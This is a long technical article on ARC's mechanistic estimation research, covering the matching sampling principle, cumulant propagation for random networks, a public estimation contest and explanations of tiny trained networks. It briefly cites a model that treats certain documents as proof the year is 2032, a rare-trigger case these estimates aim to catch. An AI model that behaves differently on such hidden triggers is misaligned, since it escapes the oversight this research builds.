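To close the loophole, ARC makes G answer questions that π was not written for. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and the random bits x, and G has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c. In chess, for example, c could be a position and x the random choices that two programs make as they play on from it. The average over x is then White's chance of winning from that position. Since π cannot depend on c, it has to help with positions in general. The new condition on the error is

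E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))],

where E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and random bits. The conditions on length, time and being mechanistic stay the same. ARC calls this version its mainline statement of the principle.

The repair works only if there are too many possible contexts for π to store a list of answers. A 40-bit context c has about a trillion possible values, so for a network with a trillion parameters, a complete list would be about as long as the network, and each additional bit would double its length. If c is only a few bits long, π can still store every answer.

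ARC does not require G to be accurate for every c, because c might be a program that M_θ runs on x. G would then have to predict the behaviour of even the worst possible program without help from π, which ARC considers too much to ask. The condition limits only the average squared error across contexts, so G's squared error could be 10,000 times the limit in one context in 10,000 if it made no errors elsewhere. The condition therefore does not guarantee that G is accurate in any particular rare context, such as the documents that Hilton's model treats as proof that the year is 2032.

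### Broader versions of the principle

The tolerance ε is almost unnecessary. For any network, we can build a larger one that runs it on *m* independent inputs and returns the average. The larger network has the same average output, but it takes *m* times as long to run and its variance is *m* times smaller. An estimator that matches one run of the larger network therefore matches *m* runs of the original. So the principle with ε = 1 nearly implies the full principle, except that the full principle requires a single estimator that works for every *m*.

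The same trick suggests that mechanistic estimates could also match sampling methods that are cleverer than a plain average. If we treat the clever method itself as the network, with its random choices as x, then an estimator that matches one run of this network matches the clever method. ARC's reason is that clever methods gain their advantage by exploiting structure, which a mechanistic estimator could exploit too. Wu and colleagues extend the conjecture to any estimation procedure, provided the mechanistic estimator also has access to the training run or other process that selected the parameters. Their intuition is that checking things blindly should never work better than choosing carefully what to check.

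In the most general case, M is an interpreter that runs θ as a program for at most a million steps. Any network can be written as such a program, with a fixed overhead in length for each architecture, so an estimator for the interpreter would yield one for every architecture.

ARC also considers a version in which θ is empty and the program is the random context c. Then π has nothing to describe, so G has to find any structure by itself. Because every program has some chance of being drawn, G's estimates must converge to the right answer for every program as ε shrinks. ARC calls this version arguably bold and expects that such an estimator would have to search systematically for structure.

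### Finding the explanation while the network trains

The matching sampling principle covers only whether an explanation exists, and an explanation is no use if nobody can find it. The train-and-explain conjecture therefore adds a training algorithm T and an explaining algorithm E. Both take the same string of random bits, the seed s, as input. T turns the seed into parameters, θ = T(s), and E turns it into an explanation, π = E(s). In ordinary training, the seed determines the initial parameters and which examples the network sees at each step.

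The conjecture is that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that for every T there is an E with Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)), such that G meets the three conditions for every ε. The condition on the error now averages over seeds as well as contexts:

E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x(M_{T(s)}(c, x))].

Since E has the seed and roughly as much time as T, it can reproduce the training run and access every intermediate setting of the parameters. If T produced a clear program and then obfuscated it, E could therefore base its explanation on the clear version.

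ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan of building π alongside θ to a proof by induction. The base case is a network with random initial parameters. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates π after each step of gradient descent, so that π continues to describe whatever structure G needs. ARC has solved part of the base case and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

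If neither T nor E has any limit on its computation, the conjecture reduces to the matching sampling principle, because T can search for the worst possible θ and E for the most helpful π. ARC thinks that whatever limits on time or memory T works under, some E with the same limits should be able to find an adequate explanation. The conjecture covers every possible training algorithm, so a single contrived T with no matching E would refute it. That would not defeat ARC's plan, which needs an E only for the algorithms developers use. But a proof of the conjecture might not show how to construct the E that ARC needs.

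If finding the explanation with E takes exactly as long as training the model with T, the alignment tax is 100%. The Alignment Research Center calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". But the conjecture allows any constant factor, so it could still be true if E always took twenty times as long as T, which would make the tax 2,000%. The tax also leaves out the time needed to run G, which is about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network for each estimate.

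The conjecture rules out a factor that keeps growing as training runs get longer. ARC also treats this as a practical test. Christiano told a reader of *returning to arc*, in a reply, that ARC would give up on a method that didn't scale as well as training.

### Why G cannot check the explanation

None of these statements requires G to verify that π is accurate, so G may return a wrong estimate if π contains a false claim about the network. ARC considered requiring verification but decided against it, at least for the train-and-explain conjecture, for two reasons. The conjecture already guarantees accuracy, on average over seeds, when E produces the explanation. Also, some true and important facts about a network have no short argument that G could check.

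ARC's example is a T that tries many random settings of θ and keeps an unlucky one, whose average output is much higher than its structure would suggest. The network is an outlier only because T searched for one. E can detect this from the search, but it can only state in π that θ is unlucky, and G has to take that statement as given.

To see how hard verification would be, suppose, as an extreme case, that every θ gives an independent random function. Let θ have 1,000 bits, and let each function have 2²⁰ inputs (about a million) and output 0 or 1 on each. A typical function outputs 1 on 50% of its inputs, give or take 0.05 percentage points. But among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions, the one that outputs 1 most often should be about 37 times further from 50%, at roughly 51.8%.

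Sampling with 2,000 runs has a typical error of 1.1 percentage points. A mechanistic estimator that can't rely on π's claim starts from 50% and corrects only for the inputs it has checked, so it needs about 400,000 runs to get equally close, 200 times as many. In the worst case, this factor grows in proportion to the length of θ.

A version of the principle with verifiable explanations would therefore have to give G more time, up to O(|θ| · Time(M_θ)/ε²). For a network with a trillion parameters, the extra factor is about a trillion. ARC does not expect this much computation to be feasible in practice.

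The unlucky network also makes it harder to decide what belongs in π and what should be left to G. In the ten-bit circuit, π did not include the 49% average because it was an accident. If T had selected that circuit for its unusual average, π should have included that fact.

So a regulator who received θ and π from a developer they didn't trust would also need evidence that E had produced π from the training run that produced θ. Otherwise, the developer could have altered π to lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. A formal proof doesn't require such evidence, because anyone can check it without trusting its author.

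The regulator could repeat the computation from the seed, but this would take as much compute as training the model and running E again. Even that would not be enough if the developer had tried many seeds and submitted the one with the most favorable estimate, because the conjecture limits only the average error over random seeds. Developers who want to know how their own model will behave don't face this problem, and they are the users ARC mainly has in mind.

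One of ARC's ideas for the form of π would allow a partial check. Here π is a compressed version of θ, a much shorter program that can rebuild the parameters in time proportional to their length. G would run the program to confirm that it produces θ, then apply a method designed for parameters that nobody can efficiently compress further. ARC hopes that any structure that could mislead G would also allow a shorter description of θ.

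This check would not help with the unlucky network. "The unluckiest of all the settings" is a short description, but rebuilding θ from it means repeating the search, which takes far too long. ARC also no longer thinks the idea works quite as first stated. A model might begin by applying a one-way function (easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its own weights, and the useful thing to compress might then be the output instead of the weights. It is also unclear whether E could find such a compression as quickly as T finds the parameters.

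### One explanation, many compute budgets

In 2026 Christiano described a somewhat different estimator. Instead of a single G, ARC now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X | π), one for each compute budget *m*, where X is the quantity to be estimated and π is an explanation. If X is random, like the average output of a network with random parameters, the estimates should be accurate even if π is empty. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π that also has roughly a trillion parameters. Given this π, the same estimators should estimate the answers to random questions about the network as well as they estimate random quantities without an explanation.

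The budget *m* corresponds to 1/ε² in the matching sampling principle, and the random question corresponds to c. The main change is in how ARC thinks about π. E would build π during training to capture the structure of the network itself, rather than to answer any particular question. In the comments on *returning to arc*, Christiano distinguishes the structure a model has learned, all of which π should capture, from an exponential amount of unstructured detail in the model's behaviour. The estimators would fill in more of that detail as *m* increases. In the ten-bit circuit, π would be the same for every budget. G₅₁₂ would check half of the 1,024 settings, and G₁₀₂₄ would check them all.

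Christiano adds the qualification that a very specific question, one that takes *n* bits to specify, may need another *n* bits of explanation on top of the trillion parameters. These extra bits add negligibly to the length of π, and allowing them partly answers the worry about rare contexts, since someone who can specify a context can supply extra advice about it. But somebody still has to find that advice, and nobody can do so for a context they haven't thought of.

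Christiano now also makes the bold conjecture that, for every problem, mechanistic estimates improve with additional compute faster than the best empirical method does. This is stronger than the claim that they can match sampling. Chess would be a demanding test. An explanation of a chess program should let us predict how often it beats another program from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. The estimate would need explanations of both programs, and Christiano expects a chess network to be about as hard to explain as a language model. Networks with random parameters are a much easier starting point, because T has done no learning and π can be empty.

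## Networks with random weights: estimates without any explanation

The explanation π can be empty for an untrained network, so ARC can work on the estimator alone. ARC has to solve this case anyway, because every network starts training with random weights.

The main results are about the multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of network. Each layer has *n* neurons, where *n* is the network's width. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function to it, usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Wu and colleagues draw every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 2/*n*. The inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the task is to estimate the average of each output.

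If we average the output over all possible weights as well as over inputs, the result is 0 by symmetry. But the average output of a particular network is usually not close to 0, so an estimator has to use that network's weights. Most earlier theory of wide random networks fixes the input and averages over the weights, which is a different problem.

### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues' method summarises the distribution of a layer's activations with numbers called cumulants and uses them to calculate the next layer's cumulants, without ever running the network on an input. Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced this approach, called cumulant propagation, for arithmetic circuits in 2022.

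The first-order cumulant of a variable is its mean. The second-order cumulant of two variables is their covariance, and a variable's covariance with itself is its variance. The third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is what remains of the average product once we have accounted for the means and covariances:

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + E[X]·Cov(Y,Z) + E[Y]·Cov(X,Z) + E[Z]·Cov(X,Y) + κ(X,Y,Z).

Setting a higher-order cumulant to zero is also a case of the presumption of independence, because it assumes that a group of variables has no connection beyond those within its smaller subgroups. For Gaussian variables, all cumulants above second order are zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

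The input has means of 0, variances of 1, and no other cumulants. From there, the method alternates between two steps.

The first step handles the weighted sums and adds no error of its own. If a layer's activations have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, their weighted sums under the weight matrix W have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. A cumulant of order *k* changes in the same way, with *k* copies of W.

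The second step handles the activation function approximately. In a wide network, each neuron's weighted sum *z* has many terms, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian. The method replaces ReLU with a Hermite expansion, the polynomial that fits it best for a Gaussian with that neuron's mean and variance. For mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic is about 0.2 + 0.5*z* + 0.2*z*². Wu and colleagues give a formula for the cumulants of such polynomials in terms of the cumulants of *z*, and the method keeps only the formula's largest terms.

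The method tracks cumulants up to order K. A layer has roughly *n*^K cumulants of order K, so the compute budget limits K. After the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimated average outputs.

This simple version is not accurate enough. The formula for the covariance of two activations is a series in powers of the covariance of their weighted sums. For two different neurons, the covariance of the weighted sums is typically about 1/√*n*, so the later terms are tiny. A neuron's variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, so cutting off its series leaves a large error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate these repeated-neuron terms separately, which for K = 2 makes the variance of a Gaussian exact. When K is odd, they also track one extra number, which for K = 1 is the layer's total variance. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling as width increased,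 and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

### A network small enough to do by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first hidden layer computes a = ReLU(x₁) and b = ReLU(x₂), and the second computes ReLU(a − b). We want the average of the result.

1. The mean of a is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, and its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The same is true of b. Their covariance is 0 because they depend on different inputs.
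2. The difference a − b therefore has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, which is a standard deviation of 0.826.
3. If a − b were Gaussian, the average of ReLU(a − b) would be 0.826 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329.

The true average is 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282. The estimate is 17% too high because a − b is not Gaussian. For example, it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, whenever both inputs are negative. Including the fourth-order cumulant of a − b lowers the estimate to about 0.313. (The third-order cumulant is 0 by symmetry.)

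This correction is 5% of the estimate when the neuron adds up two terms. If it added up 256 such terms with equal weights, half of them negative, the correction would be 0.04%. Wider networks are easier for this method because their weighted sums are closer to Gaussian.

Now suppose b = ReLU(−x₁), so both neurons take the same input. Then a − b is x₁, and the true average is 0.399. An estimator that ignored covariance would still return 0.329. At least one of the two neurons is 0 for any input, so E[ab] = 0 and the covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. Including the covariance makes the variance of a − b equal to 0.682 + 2 × 0.159 = 1, which gives the right answer.

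The K = 2 algorithm keeps only the first term of the covariance series. Here that term is −0.25, while the full series gives −0.159, so the algorithm's estimate is 0.434. The approximation is poor because the two weighted sums are exact opposites, with a covariance of −1. In a random network of width 256, two neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/16, so the first omitted term is only about 2% of the term kept.

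### Accuracy and cost on wide networks

The table shows how error and computation vary with K, according to Wu and colleagues. Computation is measured in FLOPs (single additions or multiplications), and the table gives the leading term for a ReLU network with L hidden layers. For K = 3 and K = 4, that term is for a faster "factorized" version of the method, which stores the highest-order cumulants in compressed form.

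| K | Highest cumulants tracked | Mean squared error | Cost in FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | means (and total variance) | about 1/*n* | 4*n*²L |
| 2 | covariances | about 1/*n*² | 7*n*³L |
| 3 | three-way cumulants | about 1/*n*³ | 30*n*³L² |
| 4 | four-way cumulants | about 1/*n*⁴ | 24*n*⁴L² |

Sampling needs about *n*³ runs to reach an error of 1/*n*³. Each run takes about *n*² operations, so the total is about *n*⁵. For a fixed depth, the factorized method needs only about *n*³ operations.

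Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about a target mean squared error of ε². The basic method reaches it in time O(*n*²/ε²), the same as sampling. If ε² is at most about 1/*n*², the factorized version reaches it in time O(*n*/ε²), which is *n* times faster. These guarantees are weaker than one would expect from the table, because K must be a whole number and a target slightly stricter than 1/*n*² already requires K = 3.

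The theorems hold for a fixed depth as the width grows. They require independent Gaussian weights and polynomial activation functions, and ε can't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. They bound only the average error over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network may be worse. The proofs don't cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs, but for now the evidence on ReLU comes from experiments.

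Those experiments used networks of width 4 to 256 with 2 to 12 hidden layers, and five random seeds for each setting. Wu and colleagues took the average of about 17 billion runs of each network as the correct answer. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized methods were about 1,000 times better than sampling. With four hidden layers, they were about 10 to 100 times better. Sampling with carefully spaced inputs (quasi-Monte Carlo) was only 1 to 10 times better than ordinary sampling. Results were similar with two other activation functions.

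At eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/*n*)^K, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling's error does not increase with depth. In narrow networks, raising K can make the estimate worse. The method's advantage is also smaller in practice than in FLOPs, because the FLOP counts leave out redundant work that an efficient program could avoid. ARC says its unoptimised code often does worse than sampling when the two are compared by running time.

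The most encouraging result for ARC is on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the neuron's value exceeds 3, so the average became a small probability. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the K = 3 method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities around two in a million. It beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell to roughly two in a hundred million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero. This is some evidence for ARC's hope that mechanistic estimates do especially well where sampling fails, though the rare event was just a large value of a single neuron in a random network.

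The estimates are also differentiable, so gradient descent can train a network on them. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. They suggest this may be because the method's guarantees don't cover weights that training has changed, and because its errors may accumulate from step to step, whereas random sampling errors tend to cancel.

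### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

ARC has also built estimators for random problems that don't involve MLPs. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* estimates the average over x of a product F(c₁, x) × … × F(c_k, x), where the c's are random and given to the estimator. Three well-known problems have this form.

- **Half-spaces.** Each c is a random flat cut through the origin, and F is 1 if x lies on the chosen side. The average is the fraction of directions on the chosen side of every cut, which is also the probability that all *k* neurons in one random ReLU layer are active.
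- **Satisfiability.** Each c is a random clause such as "x₁ or not x₅ or x₇", and F is 1 if x makes it true. The average is the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy the whole formula.
- **Permanents.** Each c is a row of a random matrix of 0s and 1s. The average is proportional to the number of ways to pick a 1 from every row without using any column twice.

Multiplying everything out would take exponential time. ARC's estimator instead multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step. Each simplification uses only the distribution of the remaining factors to identify which features of the partial product are likely to affect the final average, and discards the rest. Cumulant propagation similarly calculates the next layer's cumulants and drops the least useful ones.

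For half-spaces and satisfiability, these estimators match or beat sampling up to logarithmic factors. For permanents, they are further behind sampling. ARC says the approach has generally worked when the problem has a lot of symmetry. That dependence on symmetry is a significant limitation for a method meant to extend to trained networks.

ARC hoped to turn results like these into a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic", which still has only an informal definition. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N after N runs. Adding these errors over all N gives the "cumulative squared error", which is infinite for sampling because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves a finite total, which is equivalent to a logarithmic speedup over sampling. AI systems could then search for estimators with this precisely defined property.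 Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that ARC found such estimators for random satisfiability formulas and for certain products of random tensors.

An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture during a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, and the researchers verified it in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The counterexample refutes a version of the conjecture that counts how often the estimator looks up random values, which makes the version about computing time very likely false too. Hilton and colleagues say it is only a small setback for the matching sampling principle and doesn't refute it, since that principle requires only that mechanistic estimates keep up with sampling. The counterexample does make a simple formal test for "mechanistic" less likely. Even a finite total would not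 have been a complete test, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often achieve one without being mechanistic. The work took about a person-year, which Hilton and colleagues now consider a strategic mistake because they could have predicted that an AI system would soon have a good chance of solving the problem.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened the problem of random MLPs to the public in 2026. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) wrote that ARC's methods break down as depth grows and that they were very confident others could improve them. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but the organisers strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

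An entry receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns an estimate of every neuron's average activation. Only the last layer counts towards the ranking. According to AIcrowd's *problem setup*, the score for each network is

mean squared error × max(0.1, compute used ÷ compute budget),

and lower scores are better. The second factor rewards entries for using less compute, but using under a tenth of the budget brings no further benefit. If an entry exceeds the budget, the grader replaces its prediction with zeros. Public leaderboard scores do not decide the Phase 2 score prizes. For those, AIcrowd runs each team's chosen entry again on new networks.

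In Phase 1 the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, four times as deep as in the warm-up round. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. One team that had spent most of its effort on analytic estimates concluded in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that this had been "the wrong branch".

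*A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), includes a useful comparison between two entries from the same team, one mechanistic and one based mainly on sampling. The mechanistic entry improved on third-order cumulant propagation, cutting the squared error by 77% in a matched test. The sampling entry ran the network on 66,048 carefully spaced inputs and had about a fourteenth of the mechanistic entry's error on the leaderboard. But it was a hybrid, because it also used an analytic calculation of the first nine layers to correct the sampled average, which reduced its error by about 18%.

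Another contestant tested how well an estimator would do using only the true means and covariances at every layer. It would have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, better than the hybrid's 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ and about thirty times better than the mechanistic entry. So most of the mechanistic entry's error probably came from inaccurate cumulants carried forward through the layers, not from the final Gaussian approximation.

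For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduced L/*n* from 1/8 to 1/64. If Wu and colleagues' conjecture about depth is right, the reduction should have cut the error of third-order propagation by a factor of about 500.

*Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo, describes a third-order method that ranked around tenth on the public leaderboard in September and scored about 200 times better than plain sampling. Clever sampling had beaten plain sampling by a factor of about seven in Phase 1, and a similar gain here would still have left it far behind the third-order method. The published factorized algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the compute budget, so 504aldo found ways to represent the third-order cumulants with less compute. They also found that a simple multiple of the covariances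 could replace most of the fourth-order information, which halved the error with almost no extra compute.

This entry was only partly mechanistic, because 504aldo fitted some of its constants to sample networks. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction. The two phases together support Wu and colleagues' account of when cumulant propagation works. The method can beat sampling by a wide margin when the network is much wider than it is deep, but nobody in the contest had a mechanistic method that beat sampling on the 256-by-32 networks.

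### Outside the wide random case

Wu and colleagues leave open whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or as the required error shrinks while the width stays fixed. Their theorems don't cover recurrent networks, because these apply the same weights at every step and the proofs need independent weights in each layer. The theorems also don't cover inputs such as ordinary text, which are available only as examples, not as a formula.

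Handling trained weights, the inductive step in ARC's plan, is harder. The method works because nearly all the higher-order cumulants of a wide random network are small, so it can drop them without checking each one. Training can make particular cumulants large. For example, a random network is very unlikely to contain two neurons that read x₁ and −x₁, but gradient descent might produce such a pair if the pair lowered the loss. A single layer of width 256 has about 180 million distinct fourth-order cumulants, and a trained network's behaviour might depend on a few of them. An estimator for trained networks would need a π that identifies those few.

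## Trained networks: how far explanations have been found

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) came closest to building π during training when it studied a network with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer stay random, and gradient descent trains only the weights out of it. In November 2025, ARC called this work its first serious foray into trained networks. It had a definite proposal for what π should contain, but not yet a complete estimator.

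### A trained layer on top of a random one

The network has n₀ inputs, n₁ hidden neurons and one output, with n₁ much larger than n₀. Hidden neuron *i* computes φ(wᵢ·x), where wᵢ is its list of random weights and φ is an activation function. The network adds these up using the trained weights vᵢ,

f(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x) + v₂φ(w₂·x) + …,

and applies a final activation function to f(x). The task is to estimate the average output over Gaussian inputs. ARC wants an estimator that matches sampling for every possible v, and an algorithm that reads the full record of training and writes π in linear time.

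Cumulant propagation can fail here because it drops high-order cumulants, which training can make large. For example, the third-order cumulant of f is a sum over all triples of hidden neurons, with each term multiplied by three of the v's. Most of these terms cancel if the v's have random signs, but training can produce signs that make them add up. The same can happen with the tenth-order cumulant.

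ARC therefore works with f itself. A polynomial in the inputs approximates f well, and the explanation π consists of that polynomial's coefficients in the Hermite basis, which form a series of tensors (tables of numbers). The degree-1 coefficients form a list of n₀ numbers, the degree-2 coefficients an n₀ × n₀ matrix, the degree-3 coefficients an n₀ × n₀ × n₀ array, and so on.

G can calculate the cumulants of f from the tensors. Suppose f has only a constant c, a list a and a symmetric matrix B:

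f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ + Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ(xᵢxⱼ − δᵢⱼ),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Then

- the mean is c;
- the variance is a·a + 2 tr(B²);
- the third-order cumulant is 6 aᵀBa + 8 tr(B³),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Each term joins copies of the tensors together. For instance, aᵀBa is a chain with an *a* at each end, and tr(B³) is a closed loop of three B's. Tensors of degree 3 and above allow branching joins, and a function built from ReLUs needs tensors of unlimited degree, so each cumulant becomes an infinite sum. Once G has enough of the cumulants of f, it can work out the average after the final activation function.

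The explanation π has to be about as short as v, which has n₁ entries. With 100 inputs and a million hidden neurons, the degree-3 tensor has 100³, or a million, entries, so π has room for tensors up to about that degree. ARC estimates that π can hold all the tensors G needs as long as 1/ε² is less than n₁.

ARC also believes an algorithm can learn the tensors in parallel with gradient descent. It gave no procedure, but the form of f makes this plausible. Because f is linear in v, a change to vᵢ changes each tensor by that amount times neuron *i*'s own tensor, which depends only on wᵢ. Adding up a million such changes after every training step would take far longer than the step itself. But gradient descent changes each vᵢ in proportion to neuron *i*'s response to the current training example, so in a very wide layer the sum over neurons is close to an average over random neurons, which depends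 only on the example. Updating a tensor this way would take roughly one operation per entry, which is comparable to updating v.

The unsolved part in November 2025 was the infinite sum. G can approximate it by brute force in the time allowed if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but if the layer is only large, G needs faster ways to calculate each join and a way to skip those that hardly matter. ARC was working on a rule for skipping joins. A join can contribute substantially only if every tensor in it has a large operator norm, meaning that it can greatly stretch some input, so G can stop a calculation as soon as it produces a tensor with a small norm. ARC had made substantial partial progress but didn't know whether the finished algorithm would beat sampling in practice. The algorithm would probably be complicated and therefore slow, but a method that matches sampling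 for the worst v might do better than sampling for a typical one.

Even a complete solution would cover little of what happens in ordinary training. In this problem, the hidden neurons compute the same functions throughout, and training changes only how much each one contributes to the output. Training an ordinary network also changes what the hidden neurons respond to, and an explanation would have to account for those changes. The possible next steps ARC lists are training both layers and studying deeper networks, narrower hidden layers and other input distributions.

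### The plan for deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC still described updating π at every gradient step of a deeper network as future work. One idea is that π could specify a structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. The estimator would then treat the weights as random draws from this distribution, just as it treats an untrained network's weights as random draws from the usual one. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest splitting the weights into a random part and a structured part that training selects to give a low loss.

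Winer connects this idea with sophistication, a concept from the theory of computation. The sophistication of a string is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set of which the string is a typical member. A random string has low sophistication, because "all strings of this length" is a short description of such a set. Applying the concept to weights would turn a worst-case estimation problem into an average-case one, the kind ARC has had some success with.

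ARC's work on half-spaces gives some idea of how far current methods are from explaining trained networks. ARC has an estimator that competes with sampling for half-spaces drawn equally from all directions. In November 2025 it believed it could also handle random half-spaces that favour one direction and have a different spread along it. It had no solution for a Gaussian distribution with an arbitrary covariance matrix, or for half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm. A trained layer probably has far more structure than one preferred direction.

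Estimates that ignore high-order structure can still be useful for training. Fischer and colleagues (2022), cited by Wu and colleagues, trained small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. They summarised the images of each digit by their cumulants, mostly just the means and covariances, and propagated these through the network. But an estimate can be good enough to train on without being as accurate as sampling.

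### Two tests for an explanation

ARC has also tried making trained networks as small as possible. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters. The next largest it has seriously studied has 432 parameters, and it does not fully understand that one.

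People found the explanations for these networks by studying the finished weights. AlgZoo therefore tests whether adequate explanations exist and whether people can find them. It doesn't test an algorithm that builds π during training.

ARC considers an explanation of a network's performance to be a mechanistic estimate of that performance. One of its two ways of judging such an estimate is to measure mean squared error against compute and compare the result with sampling, as in the matching sampling principle. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the network. Ideally, these are trained from different random seeds, but it takes less compute to make each version by adding noise to the weights of a single trained network, with enough noise to change its accuracy noticeably.

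The other test, surprise accounting, measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. ARC measures surprise in bits, so that a result with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ costs *k* bits. The total has two parts:

- the surprise of the explanation, which comes from calculations or checks within it that had unlikely results;
- the surprise given the explanation, which is how unexpected the network's accuracy still is.

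Without an explanation, each correct answer to a two-way choice is one bit of surprise, so a thousand correct answers would be a thousand bits.

ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select it. For example, choosing the best of a million random networks supplies about 20 bits of optimization, so an explanation may leave 20 bits of coincidence, which the selection accounts for. If 500 bits remained, the explanation would still be missing some structure. ARC generally considers full understanding harder than matching sampling, and it now concentrates on the latter because it is easier to work with and closer to ARC's intended uses.

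### Ten parameters

ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. A network of this kind reads the sequence one number at a time. Its hidden state, a list of *d* numbers, starts at zero, and each new number *x* updates it by

h ← ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x).

The weights are the same at every step. After the last number, another matrix, W_oh, turns h into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. The inputs are independent Gaussians.

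The smallest network studied has *d* = 2 and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the trained network led to a hand-built version that is always right. After the first number, x₀, its two neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second, x₁, they hold

ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

The score for the first position is the first of these minus the second, or x₁ − x₀. The score for the second position is x₀ − x₁, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

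The trained network works in nearly the same way, but its weights are less exact. The difference between its two scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ positive. These coefficients depend on which neurons are active, and the input plane divides into six wedges, each with its own a₀ and a₁. In four wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the network answers correctly. In the other two, the network is correct almost everywhere only if the coefficients are almost equal. They agree to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

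Because of this small mismatch, the network changes its answer along a line tilted very slightly from the true line, x₀ = x₁. The network makes mistakes only in the thin slice between the two lines, which covers about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all directions, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured error rate. This estimate takes a few arithmetic operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

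The surprise accounting goes as follows:

| Check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the 4 entries of W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of 4 wedges | 4 bits |
| The near-equality of the coefficients in the other 2 wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 bits |
| **Total** | **about 40 bits** |

The calculation was essentially exact, so the accuracy itself adds almost nothing to the total. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimization that selected the network, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. But ARC did not measure how many bits training supplied, so the comparison that defines full understanding is partly a guess even for a network with ten parameters.

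### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region separately, as ARC did for the ten-parameter network, already takes too much computation for ARC to count it as a good explanation. The researchers instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of calculations and the surprise.

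ARC produced two mechanistic estimates, which need different amounts of compute depending on which symmetries they use. When tested on noisy copies of the network, the method is about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, but is less sure than for the smaller one. Its analysis also led to a hand-built network that is right 99.99% of the time. Building a better network shows that the researchers understand the task and much of the trained network's method, but does not by itself explain why the trained network fails on 1.5% of inputs.

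### The 432-parameter network

With 16 hidden neurons and a sequence of ten numbers, the same design has 432 parameters. The trained network that ARC studied is 95.3% accurate, compared with 10% for random guessing. Over ten steps, it applies 160 ReLUs, each of which can be active or inactive, so there are too many possible combinations to work through them all.

ARC looked instead for groups of neurons that do something recognisable. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far, counting from zero. If M is the sum of their current values and *x* is the next number, then to a good approximation

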